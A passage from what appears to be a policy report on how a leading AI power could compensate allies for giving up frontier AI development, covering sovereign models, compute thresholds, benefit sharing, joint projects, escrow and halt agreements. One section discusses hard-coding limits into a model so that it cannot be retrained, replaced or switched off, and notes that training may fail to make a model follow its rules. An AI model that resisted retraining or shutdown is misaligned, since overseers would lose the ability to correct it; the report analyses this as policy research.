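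India and Singapore had similar results. In May 2025 Sarvam adapted a small model from the French company Mistral and reported an average gain of 20% on Indian-language benchmarks. In November 2025 a SEA-LION version of Alibaba's Qwen ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a benchmark of South-East Asian languages. AI Singapore had trained it on about 100 billion tokens of regional text, while Alibaba had used 36 trillion tokens to pre-train the original. The adaptation therefore took roughly 1/360 as much computing as the pre-training.

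Benchmarks made of translated exam questions can miss a model's ignorance of local law, dialect or history, because they mostly test knowledge that speakers of different languages share. Few of these benchmarks test speech, which matters in India, where many people would rather talk to a machine than type. A national programme can usefully collect recordings and documents that no foreign company has collected, and an ally could both use these itself and offer them to foreign developers.

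### Which parts are worth controlling?

Allas thinks governments should ask where in the AI supply chain, and for which uses, control is worth the cost, instead of asking whether a country has sovereign AI or not. For the motives in this section, the answers are fairly clear.

| Aim | What the state needs to control | Must it train a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Good everyday service in the national language | Local text and speech, and the means to adapt a model | No |
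| Values and history | The later stages of training, and ideally the data | No |
| Confidential records | The computers, their operator and a copy of the model | No |
| Secret work that needs the best AI | A frontier model on its own computers | Yes, unless a protector supplies a copy |

Open-weight models can satisfy much of this. Developers can even change a model's political answers after pre-training. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. But such changes may miss biases nobody thought to test for, and hidden flaws in someone else's weights are hard to rule out. Apertus is safer in this respect because anyone can inspect its training data. The supply of new open models also depends on foreign companies continuing to publish them.

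The cultural motive is harder to satisfy than the table suggests, because a national model has little influence if people prefer a foreign one. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects that if South Korea builds a frontier model, companies and public bodies will use it instead of the national foundation model (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). They could just as easily choose an American frontier model.

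A government can still require schools and offices to use a national model, or offer it for free. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026) reports that South Korea plans to spend 250 billion won ($185 million) in 2027 on free chatbots and other services that run on Korean models, with capacity for ten million users a day. That is 25,000 won (about $19) a year per daily user. The whole scheme would cost about a twentieth as much as the frontier project.

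Chatham House describes four options for middle powers: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, or hedging by combining foreign and domestic suppliers. Hedging suits these motives best, because a state can buy American models for ordinary work and keep its own for defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive records. But hedging also requires skilled staff and contracts that let the state switch suppliers, which smaller countries may find hard to manage. For a country facing an acute threat, Chatham House thinks alignment may be the most rational choice.

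Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool expensive work, such as large training runs, and keep national control over applications and language. It sees no reason to duplicate an open-weight model "for symbolic reasons" when a country can adapt one cheaply and securely. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings uses as an example, is developing Japanese models for robots and factories, but it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on American export policy.

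### Culture as a label for industrial subsidy

Sceptics suspect that talk of culture and sovereignty mainly helps companies obtain public money. The rules of South Korea's contest give them some support, because they required domestic pre-training even though adapting a Chinese model had already produced excellent Korean. The contest's slogan was about joining the world's top three AI powers. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that the ministry also asked Stanford University to recheck its count of notable Korean models.

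Much of the subsidy also leaves the country. Nvidia's chips account for 83% of the planned public investment in the frontier project, which helps explain why SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, calls Nvidia the largest supporter of sovereign AI. Korean academics and executives now want the state to buy the resulting products as well. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist quoted by 김, says the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies.

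Industrial policy and sovereignty can be compatible. A country that has trained a large model has engineers who can check, repair and adapt other people's models, and it can bargain better with foreign suppliers. Private companies may also neglect languages whose speakers can't pay much, which is a normal reason for public funding. These arguments are stronger for a modest programme like the Swiss one than for a race with Chinese developers.

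How a protector could compensate an ally depends on the purpose of the ally's AI programme. If the programme is really an industrial subsidy, the protector could replace it with money or contracts. If the ally genuinely wants to keep court records away from American judges, money would not meet that aim, but the protector could leave the ally free to pursue it.

### What an ally could keep

A deal that barred only frontier training would need a limit, most likely on computing power. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per token of training text for each parameter in use. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. According to SK Telecom (2025), its A.X K1, an earlier contest entry, has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion at a time. The table uses developers' approximate figures and leaves out later training, except for SEA-LION, for which it counts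 only the adaptation.

| Model | Parameters in use × tokens × 6 | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion × 15 trillion × 6 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 | 33 billion × 10 trillion × 6 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion × 12 trillion × 6 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| SEA-LION's version of Qwen | 32 billion × 0.1 trillion × 6 | 0.02 × 10²⁴ |

California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An ally could keep all four models under a limit at that level. But Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which is meant to halt dangerous development worldwide, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That would rule out the larger Apertus model, which its developers say is not competing at the frontier. Sarvam's model would be just under the limit, and only the adapted model would be well below it.

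South Korea's frontier project would probably break even the looser limit. Going by Nvidia's published speeds, 10,000 Vera Rubin chips running at a third of their capacity could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The government could keep the chips to run models or train smaller ones, but it would have to give up the project's main purpose.

An ally should also ask for the limit to rise as the frontier advances. Under a fixed limit, its national model would fall further behind each year until few people wanted to use it. The programme would then fail to serve its cultural purpose, even though the deal still allowed it. Better algorithms would ease this problem, because they let developers get more from the same computing power.

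The wording of a security bargain would matter as much as the number. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that tells countries a commitment to Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether anyone sent it. But similar language in a security bargain could let a protector object to a shared open model far from the frontier, so an ally would want a clause that expressly protects such models.

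A deal would forbid South Korea's frontier project, the part of its AI plans most closely linked to security. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon justifies the project partly by cyber threats, while he presents the older contest as a way to spread AI through industry and public services. A protector could address the cyber threats by sharing its best defensive models, but it would still have to persuade Seoul to give up the returns it hopes to earn from its investment.

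## Proposals that combine protection with a share of AI's gains

A protector that wanted an ally not to develop frontier AI could offer benefit sharing and power sharing as well as a promise of defence. Benefit sharing gives the ally part of AI's gains, such as money, cheap access to models or early use of new medicines. Power sharing gives it part of the control, such as a copy of the model weights or a veto over what the protector builds. The two overlap, because a large payment that the protector can't take back also makes the ally more powerful.

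A state that gives up its national AI programme has good reason to ask for power as well as benefits. Most benefits last only while the leading AI state chooses to provide them, and an ally without its own programme can do little if they stop. Cash payments lapse in Stafford and Trager's model for the same reason. The published proposals mostly offer benefits, and several include no promise of military protection, so the leading state would have to add one.

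### Chips and benefits in return for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes the least demanding plan. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, and jointly keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from countries outside the agreement. An ally could keep building frontier models that met the common safety standards. It could also choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, computing capacity reserved for its own users, training and cash. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, though O'Keefe leaves open how to fund the scheme.

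A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. Some allies have real power because the controls need their cooperation. The United States and its democratic allies together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. An ally outside that chain could do little if the United States stopped sharing. O'Keefe worries more about the opposite case, where a country accepts chips and model weights and then leaves. The leader is therefore safest sharing benefits it can switch off, though these expose an honest ally to the most risk.

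*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three things a leading country could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. After a quarrel, an ally would keep its chips, its trained engineers and any money already paid, but not its access to a hosted model. The "trusted partner" access that allies raised at the G7 summit in June 2026 would probably have been revocable in the same way.

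Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. They also note that it may be redundant if markets would spread AI anyway. The American export packages have this weakness as compensation, because they are open to countries that promise nothing. Dennis and colleagues write mainly about poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) does too, and its plan combines redistribution, technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Japan or Germany would need a different package, since they already have the computers and skilled workers to use AI and would mainly be giving up profit and control.

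### A joint project under American leadership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes giving allies a place in the leading AI project. His Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation. Those states could not escape the ban by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years. Allies that complied could then join the United States and its companies in a partnership to train frontier models. They would contribute money, chipmaking, energy and researchers, while the data centres would be in the United States under American guard.

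In time the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to it. An ally would therefore gradually give up its own frontier development in exchange for access to the models and work for its companies. Belfield expects Washington would consult the allies but make the decisions itself.

If the United States stopped keeping its side of the deal, the allies could withdraw and start their own joint project, using Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. But the East Asian allies rely on American defence against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace that defence themselves or that Britain and France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to them. The protection that makes the partnership attractive to these allies therefore also makes it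 much harder for them to leave.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, had little say in its decisions and, as Belfield notes, lost access to the bomb after the war. Britain also had a written agreement, made in Quebec in August 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Churchill accepted whatever share of the post-war industrial benefits the president considered fair. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, banned sharing nuclear secrets, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto. Close cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

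Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes firmer rights for allies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do.) Votes would be allocated by ownership, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need the support of allies with about another 15% of the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country could use switches to shut down the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The proposal deliberately limits allies' influence to a few decisions and lets the United States run the project day to day.

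Splitting the weights would give an ally with one part a veto over unlocking the model, but the ally could not run the model alone after a quarrel. The project also has to decrypt the weights somewhere to use them, and an American operator might keep a working copy unless the hardware prevented it.

This plan is modeled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, but does not claim that a joint AI project would be the right approach. The American member, Comsat, began in 1964 with a share of about 61%, which fell as other countries joined and used the network more.

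Intelsat may also be the closest case of allies accepting part-ownership in return for limits on their own development. Its members agreed not to set up separate international systems that would cause Intelsat significant economic harm. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. They accepted, but the dispute helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane. Part-ownership kept Intelsat together for decades, but its European members still wanted technology that the United States could not withhold.

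### Trading help now for limits later

Middle powers could also make the first offer. The United States needs their chips, machines, bases and diplomatic support to compete with China. In a first stage, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU countries could keep supplying these in return for access to frontier models on the same terms as American companies get, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would leave frontier development to the United States, which most of them could hardly match. Each side would enforce the exchange by threatening to withhold what it supplies.

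The allies with the most to withhold would find that threat hardest to make. If Washington refused them access, their main alternative would be to supply China and use Chinese models. Taiwan and South Korea face dangerous neighbours, and either would probably lose American protection by switching sides. The Netherlands is less exposed, so it could more credibly threaten to withhold its chipmaking machines.

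In a second stage, middle powers would ask for permanent limits on the leader before it pulled so far ahead that it no longer needed them. They could demand, for example, that the most advanced AI refuse to attack other countries or overthrow their governments, whoever gives the order. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies such limits as a way for the United States to reassure its adversaries, and much of its reasoning also applies to allies. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the document that describes how a model should behave. But training sometimes doesn't make a model follow that document, and the government could later train another model without the rule.

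To make the limit fully binding, the United States would have to give up its ability to retrain, replace or switch off its own AI. Few Americans would accept that, and nobody could correct the AI if it had other faults. A weaker rule that takes time and public debate to remove is more realistic, and it would at least give the allies some warning.

### Building without the leader

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 and co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, rejects compensation in favour of ownership. It proposes that countries with strong research but too little money to compete alone pool their computers, researchers and data. Members would contribute money and give up some control over their national projects in return for guaranteed access to jointly owned models. They would enforce the terms among themselves.

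The *Blueprint* is optimistic about cost. It projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, but it warns that its method has significant limitations and that companies may do several such projects a year. Leicht's $500 billion for an allied laboratory covers far more of what a competitive developer needs. The *Blueprint* also counts on five large European centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. At that minimum size, they would have 500,000 chips in total, a sixth of the number in Leicht's plan. The *Blueprint* argues that clever design can partly replace scale, as it did for DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, but it also reports that both companies' models performed below the frontier.

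Talent may be less of an obstacle. The *Blueprint* finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people born abroad who now work for American companies, so the project would have to persuade many of them to move.

Even a successful project would run mostly on chips from American companies, though its members would keep the chips they already had if the US government stopped further sales. The members would still have no substitute for American military protection, and the allies that most need that protection are the least likely to join.

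The rival plans could nevertheless help each other. An allied project a year behind the frontier would give its members a fallback, and a leader that knew this would have a reason to offer better terms and keep to them. Belfield similarly argues that an allied project can have bargaining value even if it never gets built. The threat to build one would be more credible if the allies had already bought some of the chips.

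### Devices for making the promises last

Governments have tried most of the devices in these proposals, though rarely for frontier AI.

| Device | Tried elsewhere | Tried for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Intelsat | Gulf state funds own shares in American developers |
| Escrow | Iranian assets during the 1981 hostage deal | No |
| Models on allied soil | American nuclear bombs at allied bases | Google sells Gemini models for customers' own servers |
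| Treaty access rights | Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors | No |
| Seats in governance | Intelsat, the F-35 programme | No joint frontier project exists |
| Automatic penalties | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | No |

Equity has the advantage of rising in value with AI profits. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a model in which foreign governments could buy shares in a company building AGI, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, so the company could share profits widely without sharing control. Suppose it has 100 shares with equal rights to profit, of which 99 carry one vote each and one carries 1,000. An ally with 20 of the one-vote shares would get 20% of the profits but less than 2% of the votes.

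Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024 and Qatar's state investment fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, but neither country promised restraint in return. A shareholding also does not entitle its owner to use the company's models.

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only when the owner has kept a promise. In January 1981, Iran freed 52 American hostages once Algeria's central bank held nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets in an account at the Bank of England. That exchange was over within hours, but a promise to share AI might have to last for decades. Patell and Guest point out that a leader could wait until it got its deposit back and then break its word.

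They also warn that sums that look large today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. A $100 billion deposit is 0.4% of the yearly income of a protector with a $25 trillion economy. If that economy grew by 13% a year, the deposit would be about 0.03% of its yearly income after 20 years.

Patell and Guest suggest using computing power as a deposit with no return date. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke the agreement. The host could be an ally, but an ally that still needed American troops might not dare to seize the chips. The United States could also take them back by force if it had overwhelming military power.

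After a quarrel with the leader, a working model on the ally's own computers is more useful to the ally than the power to punish the leader. Google's disconnected version of Gemini shows that a company can place a closed model on a customer's premises. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its cloud software in Switzerland and to let European partners use the code if a court forced it to suspend service. An ally could ask for a similar right to frontier models, with a new copy every few months. The leader's main worry would be theft, since one leak could spread the model everywhere. American nuclear bombs in Europe have electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use, but if only Washington could unlock the model, it could still cut the ally off after a quarrel.

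Treaty rights to supply have a poor record when domestic politics changes. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred such exports to countries without inspections at all their nuclear sites, and in 1982 France took over the supply. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Countries that follow the inspection rules can buy from it if they lose their supply for political reasons and cannot get fuel on the market. A neutral body could store model weights and chips in the same way, although they would need replacing far more often than uranium.

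Automatic penalties don't require a new political decision. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, a complaint of serious Iranian non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted by a deadline to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month, over Russian and Chinese objections. The procedure worked against Iran, the weaker party, but the United States had left the deal in 2018 without a comparable penalty. An ally needs automatic penalties that work against its more powerful protector.

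The easiest penalty to enforce would be to release the ally from its own promise to limit training. For instance, the limit could lapse automatically if the ally lost access for more than 30 days. This would be of little use to an ally that had already sold its chips and dismissed its researchers, so an ally should pause its programme before it dismantles anything.

Hardware might eventually enforce such terms. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every member approved it cryptographically, which would give each ally a veto that no court or legislature could overrule. Patell and Guest note that a flexible version of this technology may take several years to develop.

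### When the leader stops too

Compensation works differently if the leader also gives up frontier development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would therefore stop everyone from working towards it, possibly for decades.

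The draft would ban the largest training runs and require approval for smaller runs above 10²² operations. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move it to a monitored site. Members would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The coalition could offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, such as running existing models. MIRI distinguishes its plan from non-proliferation, which keeps a technology from the wrong hands, because the coalition would keep superintelligence from superpowers too.

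A general halt keeps the ally from losing ground to other countries, so its protector doesn't have to fill a growing military gap. American companies don't gain better tools than the ally's companies, and the ally's best engineers have less reason to leave.

The ally still loses the growth that better AI would have brought, and no country earns extra profits to compensate it with. But G in the inequality measures what the ally gives up by signing instead of refusing. If the United States and China had both stopped and sold no chips to countries that refused, the ally could not get that growth by refusing. It would then need little compensation, and might need none if it feared superintelligence. It could also keep spreading existing AI through its economy, which would bring gains for years.

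These proposals depend on stopping countries that refuse to take part. A country that kept training frontier AI after everyone else stopped could gain more than it would in an open race. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China halted, the next country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. That country could well be an American ally, so the leading countries would depend on their allies' restraint far more than they do now, and the allies could demand something in return.

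The draft allows for rewards, but also for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A country might therefore threaten an ally it had promised to defend if that ally had a secret AI programme.

Smaller members would have little protection if a leader cheated. At first the Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. Since the council would decide whether a member had violated the agreement, either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Another member could demand an explanation within five days but could not force a remedy.

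An ally would also need time to respond if a leader withdrew openly. For a similar limit signed by China and the NATO countries, Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly a rival could build a frontier data centre. Four months would be too short for an ally that had closed its laboratories and had to rebuild a research team.

### Verification, cost and politics

A government that thinks the danger is small has a reason to cheat on a halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the developer gets most of the gains from better AI, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that an agreement that relies only on verification could also be unstable, because its members can still leave suddenly.

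Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need thousands of specialised chips, but research is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what once took 27 times as many. To prevent this, inspectors would have to interview researchers and watch university laboratories as well as data centres.

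Bargains that let the leader continue also have a verification problem. An ally notices immediately if it loses access, but it may not be able to tell whether the leader is keeping a better model for itself. Regular tests of the leader's internal models by allied experts would help, though the 2026 dispute over British testing showed that Washington can easily restrict such tests.

Full compensation would be expensive. If the protector's allies had a combined annual income of $25 trillion and lost 1% of it, repaying them would cost $250 billion a year. Most of the gains from AI would belong to private companies, so the protector's government would have to tax those companies or buy what it gave away. Generous payments might also tempt other countries to start AI programmes to be paid to stop. A general halt would avoid most of these payments, but Scher and colleagues accept that it would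 hurt industry and financial markets and end the American lead in AI.

They also conceded in 2025 that there was no political will for such a halt. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but finds little polling in other countries. South Korean voters, whose government is about to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model, would have to accept that the money should be spent on something else.

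The terms that would most reassure an ally are also the hardest to get approved in the United States. A president can offer money or access to models with limited help from Congress, but a successor can withdraw the offer just as easily. A treaty would bind later presidents more firmly, but it needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and senators would have to accept foreign vetoes over American companies or copies of those companies' best models on foreign soil.
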